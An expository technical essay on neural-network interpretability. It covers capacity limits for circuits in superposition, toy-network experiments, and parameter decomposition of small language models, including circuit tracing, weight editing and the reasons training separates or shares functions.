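Giving each circuit its own neurons wastes almost all the weights. In each layer, the 1,024 separate circuits have 65,536 weights (64 each), while the large network has about 67 million. The rest must be zero to keep the circuits separate. The 10,240 overlapping circuits have 655,360 weights, which is still only about 1 per cent of the total.

The share of the network's weights that the circuits would need is Td²/D², which appears in the error formula, so the typical error is the square root of z times that share. When the circuits together have as many weights as the network, the typical error is as large as the signal even if only one circuit is active.

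A cleverer construction might reduce the noise, but it couldn't remove the limit. If the circuits are independent, changing any weight in any of them must also change the large network's weights. Sharing neurons thus replaces the condition that Td be at most D with the condition that Td² be at most D². In the example, this raises the maximum number of circuits from 1,024 to about a million, before allowing for noise.

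Adler and Shavit (2024) used this kind of counting to prove lower bounds on network size in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*. One of their tasks is to rearrange m features into a prescribed order. There are m! possible orders, and each needs its own setting of the weights, so the weights must hold at least log₂(m!) bits. For 1,000 features that is about 8,530 bits. At one bit per weight, a single square layer would need at least 93 neurons.

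The same reasoning applies to a chosen list of ANDs, outputs that are 1 only if two given features are both present. Adler and Shavit conclude that n neurons can compute at most on the order of n²/log n such outputs. The limit doesn't depend on the activation function or on how the neurons connect, and a version of it holds even if the network is wrong on a fraction of inputs. It assumes that each weight has a fixed precision and that the outputs aren't interchangeable.

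They also give an error-free construction that nearly reaches the limit. Each AND gets its own random code, which is a small set of neurons. The network adds both inputs to every neuron in the code and subtracts 1, so these neurons stay on only if both inputs are present. The next step averages over the code and removes the small values caused by overlapping codes. An input used in very many ANDs would disturb too many codes, so the construction handles such inputs separately. Its main weakness is that the required width grows quickly with the number of features active at once. For v active features, the growth factor includes 2ᵛ, which is 1,024 for ten features.

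Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, reach a lower figure for deep networks. They alternate layers that compute ANDs with layers that only clean up interference, and show that a network with D neurons per layer can imitate a logic circuit with about D^1.5 gates per layer. Ignoring logarithms, a layer of 10,000 neurons could then run a million gates, compared with 100 million at the limit of D². *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) attributes the exponent of 1.5 to how much noise the clean-up layers can provably tolerate. This clean-up requires each feature to be either present or absent, because noise can't be separated from a continuous value.

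### Why one layer seems to do much better

Some results for single layers look exponentially better than these limits. Hänni and colleagues connect each neuron to a random subset of the m on/off inputs and subtract 1, so that it responds only when at least two inputs in its subset are on. Averaging the neurons connected to both "red" and "square" then gives a good estimate of "red and square". The same layer can estimate the AND of every pair of inputs, and its width needs to grow only as a power of log m. If the inputs are already in superposition, the width grows roughly as √m, which is still far less than the number of pairs, about m²/2.

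*The Ball and the Box* (2026) finds a similar advantage when inputs are in superposition. In a single layer that is wide enough for the number of active features, the number of features whose ANDs are available grows exponentially with the width divided by the number of active features. Computing an AND reliably takes no more capacity than recovering its two features. This requires the right offset. With a midpoint offset, a layer that could have handled m features can handle only the fourth root of m, so a capacity of a trillion features would fall to a thousand.

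The two kinds of result are compatible because a layer that treats all pairs alike doesn't have to specify any particular ones. Random weights are enough, as Hänni and colleagues prove. The readout, the set of weights that averages the right neurons, specifies which AND someone wants, and these results don't count it as part of the network. Once a later layer has to use 10,000 particular ANDs, it needs weights that pick them out, so the limit on weights applies again.

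A linear probe can therefore find a combination of features that the network has never used. Hänni and colleagues give this as a reason to be cautious when interpreting probes and sparse autoencoders.

### Whole models in one set of weights

An older scheme superposes entire models. *Parameter* superposition, as *Superposition of many models into one* (2019) calls it, starts from a separate weight matrix Wₖ for each of K tasks and stores their sum after transforming each one:

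W = Σ WₖCₖ⁻¹

Each Cₖ is a matrix, such as a rotation, that belongs to one task. To perform task k, the network multiplies the input x by Cₖ before applying W. The result is Wₖx, the correct answer, plus a term WⱼCⱼ⁻¹Cₖx for every other task j. Those terms are noise, and they are small if the rotations send the inputs of different tasks into different subspaces.

Circuits can share neurons because each task's inputs leave many dimensions unused. Natural images, for instance, occupy only a small part of the space of all possible pixel values. If inputs have 1,000 dimensions but those for each task span only 50, up to 20 tasks could have perpendicular subspaces, which would let them all use every neuron and weight without interfering.

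Here many functions do share one set of weights, but the problem is easier than for the circuits above. Something outside the network supplies Cₖ, so only one task runs at a time and the network doesn't have to infer which one. A language model gets no such signal when its input changes topic from fossils to pathology.

### Rotations in a hand-built network

The formulas for circuits in superposition describe very wide networks and leave out constant factors, so the corrected construction was also tested at a practical size, in a network with weights set by hand. The network had 1,000 neurons per layer and contained 557 circuits of four neurons each, a little over twice the 250 that would fit if they shared no neurons. Each circuit neuron had six copies.

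Each circuit had to rotate a two-dimensional vector by its own fixed angle, five times in a row. Plain rotations break the third assumption, because rotating a small error produces an error of the same size and never clears it. The researchers therefore added a signal α to each circuit, with the value 1 when the circuit should run and 0 otherwise. If r is one coordinate of the rotated vector, the circuit computes

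ReLU(r + 2α − 1) − α

When α is 1, this equals (r + 1) − 1 = r. When α is 0, the expression inside ReLU is well below zero, so a small error in r disappears. The other two neurons pass α to the next layer through a step function that returns exactly 0 for values below 0.25 and exactly 1 for values above 0.75. A single neuron would double any error in α at each layer.

The assumption that the weights are uncorrelated also failed, because all 557 circuits handle α the same way. The researchers had to split the weights into an average part and an individual part and embed the two differently.

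The network worked for only a few rotations. The baseline was the error from always giving the average answer, which is 1. The typical circuit had a lower error than this for the first three rotations, or the first four if only one circuit was active. Some circuits failed sooner. All 557 beat the baseline for two rotations with one circuit active, but for only one rotation with two active. With three active, at least one circuit failed to beat it on the first rotation.

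The predictions were accurate while the errors were small. Beyond a certain point, noise began to switch on neurons that should have been off, which let more noise through and switched on still more neurons. This process, called a "seizure", seemed to start with the α signals of inactive circuits and then spread to everything else.

The circuits' weights amounted to 0.9 per cent of the network's, close to the 1 per cent in the example with 8,192 neurons. That table therefore probably understates the errors for a network of more than a few layers. The construction worked as intended when this share was below about 0.4 per cent. With 1,000 neurons and circuits of four, that allows at most 250 circuits, as many as would fit without sharing neurons. If the same threshold held for 8,192 neurons and circuits of eight, about 4,200 would fit, four times as many as without sharing. The advantage of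 sharing grows with D/d, so sharing may be worthwhile only in wide networks made of narrow circuits.

A network designed for rotations could do better, for example by storing the α signals once and copying them forward. Layers that clean up noise would also help with α, but not with the rotated vector, because its values are continuous. The test therefore measures how well one general-purpose method performs, not the best performance possible on this task.

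### What training finds

Newgas trained networks on the universal-AND problem, in which the network must compute the AND of every pair of inputs. The networks had 100 inputs, which form 4,950 pairs, and a hidden layer of 1,000 neurons. Three inputs were on at a time.

The trained networks solved the problem without using small overlapping groups. Each neuron gave every input one of two weights, such as 0.1 or −0.25, in no apparent pattern. For any pair of inputs, the neurons therefore fall into four classes. The table shows each class's approximate activation for weights of 0.1 and −0.25 and an offset of 0.05, ignoring the other 98 inputs. The signs show which weight the first and second inputs have.

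| Inputs on | A (+, +) | B1 (+, −) | B2 (−, +) | C (−, −) | 4(A + C − B1 − B2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
| first only | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| second only | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| both | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The last column is the AND. Other inputs add noise to each neuron, but the readout removes most of it by averaging over hundreds of neurons. The next pair sorts the same neurons into four different classes.

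Every neuron therefore contributes to all 4,950 outputs. If a sub-network is the set of neurons that help to compute one AND, all the sub-networks are identical. This remained true when Newgas provided enough neurons for each pair to have its own, so a shortage of neurons can't be the reason. Newgas estimates that when few inputs are on, spreading each computation over all the neurons gives less error than the sparse design of Hänni and colleagues, because it averages over more neurons. Weight decay, a common part of training that penalises large weights, also favours many small weights over a few large ones.

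The set-up avoids most of what makes sharing difficult in a deep network. Each input and output has its own coordinate, there is only one computing layer, and the readout has millions of weights, so noise doesn't accumulate and the number of weights isn't a constraint. Preliminary work by a researcher who helped develop the corrected construction suggests that this matters. Her one-layer toy networks also didn't connect circuits sparsely to the neurons at first, but did so after she added noise to their inputs to imitate the conditions in a later layer.

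*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced a toy network that seemed to compute 100 ReLU functions with 50 neurons. In *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (2026), Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues traced its success to a side effect of the design. A path around the neurons carried a mixture of the other inputs to each output, which in effect changed the target from ReLU(x) to ReLU(x) + Mx, where M is a mixing matrix. The network gained its advantage by fitting this mixture. When Bhagat and colleagues removed M, the network did no better on sparse inputs than one that computes 50 of the functions and ignores the other 50.

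Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, then removed the extra path and changed how training measures error. With the usual squared error, the network still learned only half of the functions. When errors were raised to the fourth power instead, it learned all 100 about equally well, and its loss was about 28 times lower than that of a network which computes 50 functions exactly. This is because higher powers penalise concentrated errors more heavily than spread-out ones. Under squared error, one error of 1 and two errors of 0.7 give almost the same loss, 1 and 0.98. Under the fourth power, the losses are 1 and 0.48.

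The solution resembles the sparse constructions. Each function has a codeword of five to seven neurons, and each neuron belongs to 10 to 12 codewords. Two codewords chosen at random would share only about 0.6 of a neuron on average. To test whether the codewords identify the functions, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim moved the activations from one input onto the neurons of another input's codeword. In every pair they tried, the network's strongest output was then the one for the second input.

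This is probably the clearest experimental example so far of training producing overlapping functional groups that compute more than separate neurons could. But each "circuit" is only a single ReLU, the network has just one computing layer, and the gain is only a factor of two. Whether the groups appear depends on the loss, and language models are trained with neither of the two losses used here. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim leave open whether the result extends to several layers. They also mention a hand-designed network by Gibson that makes no errors when exactly one circuit is active.

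Codes like these also appear in networks trained on logic. In *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025) analysed several small networks that had learned Boolean functions by gradient descent, and found "feature channels" that share neurons in much the way Adler and Shavit had proposed. Evidently, training does not tend towards any single solution. Shi and colleagues likewise conclude that what small networks learn depends on their architecture and loss.

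A network can also handle many cases with few neurons and no superposition. In one experiment, a network had to recognise whether a first name and surname together named one of eight famous athletes. The researchers first designed a solution with six neurons, each responding to four of the athletes, so that a correct name activates three neurons and a wrong one activates at most two. The same scheme would need only 12 neurons for 64 athletes.

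The six-neuron network they trained partly used this method, but some of its neurons used another, which gives each first name a score and the matching surname the opposite score. If "Babe" is +1, "Ruth" −1, "Peyton" +2 and "Manning" −2, then "Babe Ruth" and "Peyton Manning" both add up to zero, and "Peyton Ruth" adds up to 1. Two neurons are enough to detect any nonzero total, positive or negative, however many names there are, as long as no name appears in two pairs. The number of cases a network gets right therefore doesn't measure how many circuits it contains. The output of these two neurons shows whether a name is famous but doesn't identify the athlete, so a later layer couldn't use it to look up the athlete's sport.

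The evidence for large language models is indirect. If they run many circuits in superposition over many layers, they should have some way to suppress noise. Hänni and colleagues cite as weak evidence of this a finding that small changes to GPT-2's activations barely affect its output, as if the model were correcting them. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* mentions more specific evidence of error correction for individual features in these models, from 2026 work also by Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim.

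Real models may not come close to the limit on circuits. One of the researchers behind the rotation test has described very early results from splitting the weights of models such as GPT-2 Small into independent pieces. The splits rarely produced more pieces than a layer has neurons, let alone the square of that number. A model may need fewer independent circuits than one would expect from the facts it stores, because many facts can share a circuit. "The capital of France is" and "The Eiffel Tower is in" both lead to "Paris", and the same neurons could produce that answer for both. Reusing a circuit this way would save neurons without any superposition.

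## Computations spread across layers and attention heads

A designer chooses a model's layers and attention heads, but training doesn't require a function to fit inside one of them, and some functions can't. Christensen and Smith (2025), in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, trained a two-layer transformer with one attention head per layer on rows of random tokens. A special marker appears twice in each row, once at a random place and once at the end, and the model must predict the token that followed the first marker, which neither layer can do alone. In the first layer, attention adds a signal at that token's position showing that a marker came just before it. In the second layer, attention from the final marker finds this signal and copies the token.

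A function can also spread over several heads in the same layer. Hanna and colleagues treated each head as a single node, so they could include several heads in a circuit but couldn't separate two functions within one head.

Parameter decomposition ignores the boundaries between layers and attention heads. It looks for a way to split the weights into pieces that add up to the original weights, such that the model needs only a few pieces on any one input. In the first version, from early 2025, each piece was as large as the whole model, which made the method practical only for toy networks. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) uses much smaller pieces and ablates them at random to find out which ones matter.

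Christensen and Smith adapted this method to transformers. In their toy model, it found one piece in each query, key and value matrix except the second layer's value matrix, which had 11, probably because it has to distinguish 128 possible tokens. They also decomposed GPT-2 Small using only two sentences, one about Kobe Bryant playing basketball and one about Tiger Woods playing golf. Removing one or two directions from the first MLP layer made the model less likely to name the right sport for one athlete but hardly affected its answer for the other. The model could still name Tiger Woods as the most famous athlete in golf.

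*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun et al., 2026) was the first paper to decompose all the attention and MLP layers of a language model trained on ordinary text, using a method called adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD).

### Splitting a weight matrix

VPD splits each weight matrix into rank-one matrices. A rank-one matrix has the form uvᵀ and turns an input x into u(v·x), which is the vector u scaled by how far x points along v.

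Take the matrix W with rows (3, 1) and (1, 3), which turns (1, 1) into (4, 4) and (1, −1) into (2, −2). One way to split it is to make each column a separate piece. Another is

W = 2(1, 1)(1, 1)ᵀ + (1, −1)(1, −1)ᵀ

Suppose the network only receives multiples of (1, 1) or (1, −1). The split by columns then needs both pieces for every input. The other split needs only one, because the piece that reads (1, −1) outputs zero for (1, 1), and vice versa. The pieces add up to W in both splits, so the choice of split has to depend on the inputs.

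VPD allows more pieces than a matrix has rows or columns, so that it can describe circuits in superposition. Whatever the pieces leave out goes into a remainder, Δ:

W = Σ uᵢvᵢᵀ + Δ

### Deciding which pieces an input needs

For each piece and each token position, a second network predicts a causal importance, g, between 0 and 1. A value of 1 means that the piece has to stay on. A value of 0 means that switching it off should not change the model's output. To test these predictions, VPD multiplies each piece by

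m = g + (1 − g)r

where r can be any number from 0 to 1. If g is 1, m is always 1. If g is 0, m can take any value from 0 to 1, so the piece may be on, off or partly on. The remainder always has an importance of 0.

The output should stay the same for every combination of these settings. Suppose one piece adds 5 to some value and another subtracts 5. Removing both leaves the value the same, but removing only one changes it, so both count as important.

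Without this rule, the method could create a separate piece for each training text that reproduces the model's output on that text but describes nothing inside the model. The rule excludes such pieces because they would spoil the output on other texts whenever they were partly on. This matters because the network that predicts g is very large. Its published dimensions imply about 540 million weights, eight times as many as the language model it describes.

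Nobody could test every combination, so VPD uses some random settings of r and some that an adversarial search has chosen to do as much damage as possible. Training minimises

L = 0.5 L₁ + 0.5 L₂ + 0.0002 L₃ + 0.0001 L₄ + 10⁷ L₅

| Term | Formula | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| L₁, random ablation | D, with random r | Preserve the output under typical ablations |
| L₂, adversarial ablation | D, with r chosen to maximise it | Preserve the output under the worst ablations |
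| L₃, importance | Σ gᵖ per token | Use few pieces on each token |
| L₄, frequency | Σ gᵖ log₂(1 + n) per token | Split up pieces that serve many tokens |
| L₅, remainder | average of Δ² | Make the pieces add up to the weights |

D is the KL divergence between the original and ablated models' predictions, which is 0 when they are identical. The sums in L₃ and L₄ run over all the pieces, and n is the total of gᵖ for one piece over a batch, roughly the number of tokens on which it is needed. During training, p falls from 2 to 0.4. This raises the penalty on an importance of 0.01 from 0.0001 to 0.16, which pushes small values towards zero.

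### Ten thousand pieces, 205 at a time

The language model has 67 million parameters, four layers and six attention heads per layer. Bushnaq and colleagues started VPD with 38,912 pieces for the model's 24 attention and MLP matrices. After training, 9,972 pieces were in use, and an average token position needed 205 of those, or 2.1 per cent. The first layer had 3,709 pieces in use and the second had 848.

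Each matrix has at most 768 independent directions, so the 24 matrices together have at most 18,432. The model uses only about half that many pieces, so the total is not evidence that it runs more circuits than would fit without superposition. Individual matrices could still use more than 768 pieces.

The weakness of the decomposition appears when the supposedly unnecessary pieces are off. The table gives the model's loss without the remainder. The last column shows how far into its training the original model had the same loss, as a share of its total training compute:

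| Pieces switched on | Loss | Pretraining compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces | 2.72 | 82% |
| Important pieces, others at random strength | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only pieces with g above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only pieces with g above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

A loss of 2.94 instead of 2.71 raises perplexity from about 15 to 19, so the ablated model still writes recognisable text. But switching off all the pieces with an importance of 0 increases the loss, and leaving them at random strength works better, which suggests that they still contribute something. Training also never included the case where all of them are off. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that an earlier sparse autoencoder recovered only 10 per cent when it replaced a single layer of GPT-4, although they caution that the two models may not be comparable.

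Adversarial ablation gave worse results. After 20 steps of search for the most damaging settings, the divergence from the original model was 0.83. It rose to 3.8 after 80 steps, 25 after 160 and 40 after 320. A model that gave all 50,277 tokens in the vocabulary the same probability would have a divergence of at most 10.8, so the longer searches made the model much worse than uniform guessing. The searches changed only the remainder and the parts of pieces that VPD had marked as unnecessary.

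Complete robustness may be an unrealistic requirement. Suppose 10,000 inactive circuits each add noise of 0.01 with a random sign. The noise typically adds up to about 1. If a search removes only the negative contributions, the rest add up to about 50, even though each one is tiny. To limit this effect, the test used the same settings for a whole batch of 128 texts, so the search couldn't fit the noise in one text. The collapse happened anyway, so it probably reflects real flaws in the decomposition. Bushnaq and colleagues expect that better training could make the decomposition much more robust, but they don't know how much robustness is enough.

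### One behaviour in several attention heads

An attention head computes a query vector at one position and a key vector at each position it can attend to. The dot product of a query and a key determines how much information moves between the two positions. One matrix holds the query weights of all six heads, and another holds the key weights, so a single piece can extend over every head. If two positions have activation vectors x and y, a head's score for them is a sum over all pairs of a query piece i and a key piece j:

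score = Σ (vᵢ·x)(uᵢ·Ruⱼ)(vⱼ·y)

The outer factors measure how strongly the two positions activate the pieces. The middle factor measures how well the pieces match in that head, and R is a rotation that depends on the distance between the positions.

In the model's second layer, one head puts about 60 per cent of its attention on the previous token, and several others also attend to it. Bushnaq and colleagues traced this behaviour to one query piece, needed on 97 per cent of tokens, and one key piece, needed on nearly 100 per cent. In several heads, the two pieces match best at short distances. Removing the query piece sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended to them strongly. No other query piece made a visible difference when removed.

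The heads seem to copy different information from the same place. The directions they read from overlap about as much as random directions would, or slightly less, though this evidence is weak. Superposition would require the layer to run more behaviours than the number of heads they share, so a behaviour spread across several heads is not necessarily in superposition.

Some behaviours also share pieces. The query piece for previous tokens also matches a key piece that responds to punctuation, brackets, newlines and some common words such as "the". Together, they direct attention to recent boundaries in the text. Another query piece responds to verbs such as "is" and "seems", and matches one key piece for "it" and another mainly for "there". These pairs are the overlapping functional groups that the organisation claim describes. However, the shared query piece has much the same function in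 each pair, so the overlap is reuse, like that of unit A in the four-unit network.

### A circuit for "her"

Bushnaq and colleagues also traced single predictions through the whole model. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. They searched for the pieces necessary for this prediction, then used gradients to estimate how strongly each piece directly affects later ones.

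Two paths contribute most. In the first, pieces in the first MLP layer detect that "princess" refers to a female, and attention in the fourth layer carries this information to "lost". Removing the last piece on this path changes the model's top prediction to "his". The other starts at "lost" and runs through the third MLP layer, where pieces that respond to verbs make a pronoun more likely.

The size of the circuit depends on how strictly the search tests it. A search that simply switched off all other pieces found six, while a search with adversarial ablation found 150. The table gives the probability of "her" with each circuit:

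| State of the other pieces | 6-piece circuit | 150-piece circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Off | 0.895 | 1.000 |
| Random | 0.969 | 0.999 |
| Adversarial | below 0.0005 | 0.443 |

The six pieces predict "her" more confidently than the intact model does because they leave out computations that favour other words. They are enough to produce the answer, but they are far from a full account of how the model reaches it. Earlier methods may have missed parts of the computation in the same way. For example, Hanna and colleagues tested their circuits with the rest of the network in a single state.

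For "The prince lost", the stricter search found 160 pieces. The two circuits share 95 pieces at the same positions, which gives a Jaccard index of 95/215, or 0.44. The shared pieces include the path that starts at the verb but not the one that carries "female". When the researchers ran the "princess" sentence with only the six main pieces from the "prince" circuit, the model predicted "his", so the male pronoun may be its default.

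### Editing a piece by hand

If a piece has a specific function, changing it should have a specific effect. Bushnaq and colleagues chose a piece in the third MLP layer that is active on the first character of emoticons, such as the colon in ":)", but not on ordinary colons. They replaced its write direction u with the direction that makes the model predict the letter "o", so that emoticons would become surprised faces:

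W′ = W − (u + αô)vᵀ

Here ô is the direction for "o", rescaled to length 1, and α sets the strength of the edit. The sign is negative because v·x is negative when this piece is active.

The edit worked, with some side effects. The researchers compared it with LoRA, a standard method that trains a small correction to the same matrix. With 10 training examples, LoRA had smaller side effects than the manual edit on nearby tokens but larger ones over the whole dataset. With 947 examples, LoRA had smaller side effects on both.

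This result is encouraging for an edit that needed no training, but the researchers picked a favourable case, a task for which the model had several dedicated pieces. The edit also provides evidence about when the piece is active, but little about its original effect, because the new write direction replaced the old one.

### What would count as finding no modules?

VPD assumes that a network doesn't use all of its mechanisms on every input. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that a network without this property couldn't be separated into functional units. VPD's training also rewards using few pieces, so it will return a list of pieces for any network, and only the quality of that list could provide evidence against modules.

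If a network had no modules, either most of its pieces would be necessary on every token, or switching off the rest would ruin the output. The figure of 205 pieces per token supports the assumption that the network has modules, but the ablation results only partly support it.

The number of pieces in use might also keep growing as more become available. This happens with transcoders, which are auxiliary networks that imitate an MLP layer using many features, only a few of them active at once. In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature can write to several layers, so one feature can represent a computation that spans them. But larger transcoders tend to replace one broad feature with several narrow ones, a problem called feature splitting. Bushnaq and colleagues found that 57 per cent of the features in a single-layer transcoder with about 4,000 features had more than one close match in a version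 with 32,000.

VPD avoided this problem. When the number of available pieces rose eightfold, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, and only 2.7 per cent of the pieces had several matches. The ablation rule discourages splitting one mechanism into many near-copies, because if VPD marked only one copy as important, switching on the others would make the output too large.

Even when the number of pieces is stable, the pieces themselves can vary between runs. Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the decomposition with different random starting points and matched each piece with its closest counterpart. The average cosine similarity was 0.28, compared with 0.01 before training. Read and write directions taken separately scored about 0.5, while transcoders with their usual training scored 0.6 to 0.8. The researchers suggest that a network may have many equally valid decompositions. If so,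 a piece from one run is one possible description of part of the model and may not correspond to a distinct unit in the model.

The assumption of sparse use also limits what VPD can find. In an online discussion of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, a reader objected that the most important circuits may be active on many tokens. A member of the paper's team replied that VPD had found the previous-token pair even though the model uses it almost everywhere. But he conceded that many always-active circuits in one layer would be hard to separate with VPD, as would two circuits that were always active together. Such circuits could still pass a test of double dissociation, so a failure to separate them wouldn't show that the network lacks modules.

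### Ping-pong superposition

Circuits can be hard to count even when they are never active together. *Ping pong computation in superposition* describes a hand-built network that runs one circuit at a time without error. It divides each layer into blocks of neurons and gives each circuit a different pair of blocks. The circuit's activations start in one block, move to the other in the next layer, and then move back. A strong negative signal switches off the other blocks so they don't interfere. With eight starting blocks and eight targets, the network can hold 64 circuits.

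Suppose each block is a single neuron. Eight circuits then start from neuron 1 and connect to eight different targets with weights w₁, …, w₈. Each weight is a rank-one piece that reads neuron 1 and writes to one target. Their sum reads neuron 1 and writes to all eight targets with weights (w₁, …, w₈), so it is also rank-one.

The same weights therefore have one description with 64 pieces and another with eight. Both reproduce the output exactly and need one piece per input, so they have the same importance penalty and differ only in the frequency penalty. In a batch with 100 inputs for each circuit, a merged piece is used on 800 inputs and has a frequency penalty of 800 × log₂ 801, or about 7,700. Eight separate pieces have a total penalty of 800 × log₂ 101, or about 5,300. VPD should therefore produce 64 pieces, but only because its designers added a penalty that favors rarely used pieces.

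Bushnaq and colleagues are not confident that this penalty is the best choice. They also saw signs of unwanted merging. Some pieces seemed to serve two unrelated computations, one when the input pointed along the read direction and the other when it pointed the opposite way.

Ablation gives a clearer answer for the hand-built network. Removing one of the 64 weights disables one circuit and leaves the others intact, so by the standard of double dissociation there are 64 modules. Removing neuron 1 would disable at least eight circuits at once. Ablating single weights therefore exposes a separation here that ablating single neurons would miss. Knowing which pieces an input needs is not enough to find this separation.

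### Larger models

The four-layer model is tiny by current standards, and the only test of VPD on much larger models went badly. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) compared VPD with their own method, ASPD, on one weight matrix from each of three models. In one test, a language model was given four texts that activated one piece and a fifth that activated a different piece, and had to pick out the odd one. Random guesses would be right 20 per cent of the time. In another test, the researchers removed the pieces that seemed to affect a chosen feature most. They measured how selectively this changed the feature relative to removing random pieces, so a score of 1 is no better than random.

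| Test | Method | GPT-2 Small | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odd one out | VPD | 37% | 20% | 22% |
| Odd one out | ASPD | 68% | 62% | 57% |
| Selective removal | VPD | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Selective removal | ASPD | 3.1 | 2.7 | 6.7 |

On the two larger models, VPD's pieces scored no better than chance on interpretability. Poor tuning may partly explain this, since VPD is sensitive to several settings and the designers of a rival method ran the comparison. Ignoring pieces with low importance had helped on the four-layer model, but when Cao and colleagues tried this on the larger models, the scores stayed near chance.

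ASPD also solves an easier problem. It ties each piece to a feature in the model's activations and trains the active pieces to reproduce the matrix's output. It doesn't require all the pieces to add up to the weights, or the output to survive arbitrary ablations. Its pieces can therefore be easy to interpret and useful for editing without fully explaining what the matrix does. Cao and colleagues argue that a matrix has many possible decompositions and that only the activations can show which one the model uses, but the ping-pong network shows that even the activations may be consistent with more than one.

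Another approach is to train models whose weights are mostly zero and read the remaining weights directly. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) argues that this avoids the question of whether a decomposition reflects the model or the objective used to find it. Because the approach changes how the model is trained, it can't show which parts an ordinary model contains.

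## Why training separates some functions and mixes others

Ordinary training does not explicitly reward a network for putting functions in separate groups of units or for making them share units. Either arrangement must come from indirect pressure, and researchers have proposed pressures in both directions.

### Reasons to separate

Han and colleagues argue that training should favour separable activity patterns for functions a model uses at the same time, because if the patterns interfere, each computation introduces errors into the others. Their example is predicting the next word near the end of a detective novel. The model may need logic to narrow down the suspects, social reasoning to work out their motives, and physical reasoning to judge the path of a bullet, all while processing the grammar of the same text.

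The learning argument concerns weights instead of activations. Suppose the ideal value of a weight is 1 for function A and −1 for function B, and each function's error is the squared distance from its ideal. Training on A and then on B leaves the weight at −1, where A's error is 4. Training on both together leaves it at 0, where each function's error is 1. If each function has its own weight, both errors are zero. The overwriting of old learning by new, as when B follows A, is a long-known problem in neural networks. It should matter less for language models because their training normally mixes texts on many subjects.

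Neither argument requires separate neurons. One training step on an input x changes a layer's weights by a multiple of δxᵀ, where δ is the error signal at the layer's output. This changes the layer's output for another input y by a multiple of δ(x·y), which is zero if x and y are at right angles, even if they use all the same units. Interference can therefore explain separate directions, but something else has to align those directions with neurons.

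In a brain, the need to save energy might separate functions. Neural activity uses roughly 20 per cent of the human body's energy, so a code that keeps most neurons silent saves a lot. Han and colleagues note that giving each kind of task its own neurons is one way to get such a code. Another is to give each item five random units out of 100, which also keeps most units silent, although every unit serves many items. The need to save energy therefore explains why activity is sparse, but there must be a further reason for separate groups.

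The need to limit wiring favours local groups more directly. If long connections take up more space and energy than short ones, units that exchange a lot of information should sit close together. Béna and Goodman mention two studies in which networks laid out in space, with a penalty on wiring, became modular, but both studies had to add another regularisation or optimisation technique. Units in an ordinary artificial network have no position, so the argument doesn't apply to them.

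### Reasons to share

Giving two functions separate units uses up units that could have done something else. Let s be the reduction in loss that one extra unit would bring elsewhere, c the extra loss when two functions that share a unit are active together, and p the share of inputs on which this happens. Sharing is better when

pc < s

If two functions are each active on 1 per cent of inputs, independently of each other, p is 0.0001. If they are always active together, p is 0.01, and the expected penalty for sharing a unit is a hundred times as large. With c = 1 and s = 0.001, training should make them share a unit in the first case and separate them in the second.

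When both functions need the same intermediate result, c is zero, because the unit's value is right for both. Reuse may also make learning easier. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, trained small networks on parity problems, which ask whether an odd number of certain input bits are 1. Each of four control bits selected a different group of four bits to check, and with all four control bits on, the network had to give the parity of all 16. Of 40 networks that also trained on the four 4-bit problems, 27 learned the 16-bit problem, while none of the 40 trained on it alone did.

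A network that already computes the four small parities can combine them in its next layer. This can't be the full explanation, since 19 of 40 networks with only one hidden layer also learned the combined problem, without a second hidden layer to combine the parities.

Together, the arguments make these predictions:

| | Often active together | Rarely active together |
|---|---|---|
| Same computation needed | share | share |
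| Different computations needed | separate | share if units are scarce |

If units are plentiful, both sides of the inequality are close to zero for functions that rarely meet, and chance may decide.

Nobody seems to have tested the bottom row on whole functions in a language model. A test would compare how often two functions are active on the same text with how much their neurons overlap. Han and colleagues had 46 tasks to compare but did not measure how often two of them are needed together in training text. The evidence comes from much smaller systems and is mixed.

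### Which combinations occur

*Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* (Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a test, though it studies variables instead of functions. It derives exact conditions under which an energy-efficient network whose activations can't be negative gives each variable its own neurons. These conditions depend on the range of combinations of the variables that occur, not on whether the variables are statistically independent.

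Two neurons are enough to see why. Let x and y each be −1, 0 or 1, with an average of zero, and let energy be the average squared activation. A neuron for x alone needs a baseline of 1 to avoid negative values, so its activation is x + 1. The same goes for y. Alternatively, both neurons can mix the variables:

n₁ = (x + y)/√2 + b

n₂ = (x − y)/√2 + b

The energy due to x and y themselves is the same in both arrangements, so only the squared baselines matter:

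| Combinations that occur | Separate neurons | Mixed neurons |
|---|---|---|
| All nine | 1 + 1 = 2 | 2 + 2 = 4 |
| x and y never both nonzero | 1 + 1 = 2 | ½ + ½ = 1 |

If x and y can both be −1, the mixed neurons need a baseline of √2. If at least one of them is zero at any given time, 1/√2 is enough. Using x and y together therefore favours separating them here, while using them one at a time favours mixing, even though there are enough neurons to keep them separate.

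This differs from the inequality because a single input in a million with x and y both at −1 forces the network to use the larger baseline, if it has to represent every input exactly. A network that tolerates occasional errors could ignore that input. If activations can be negative, neither arrangement needs a baseline and both are equally efficient. This may partly explain why the softplus networks of Saha and colleagues separated functions by neuron and the tanh networks did not.

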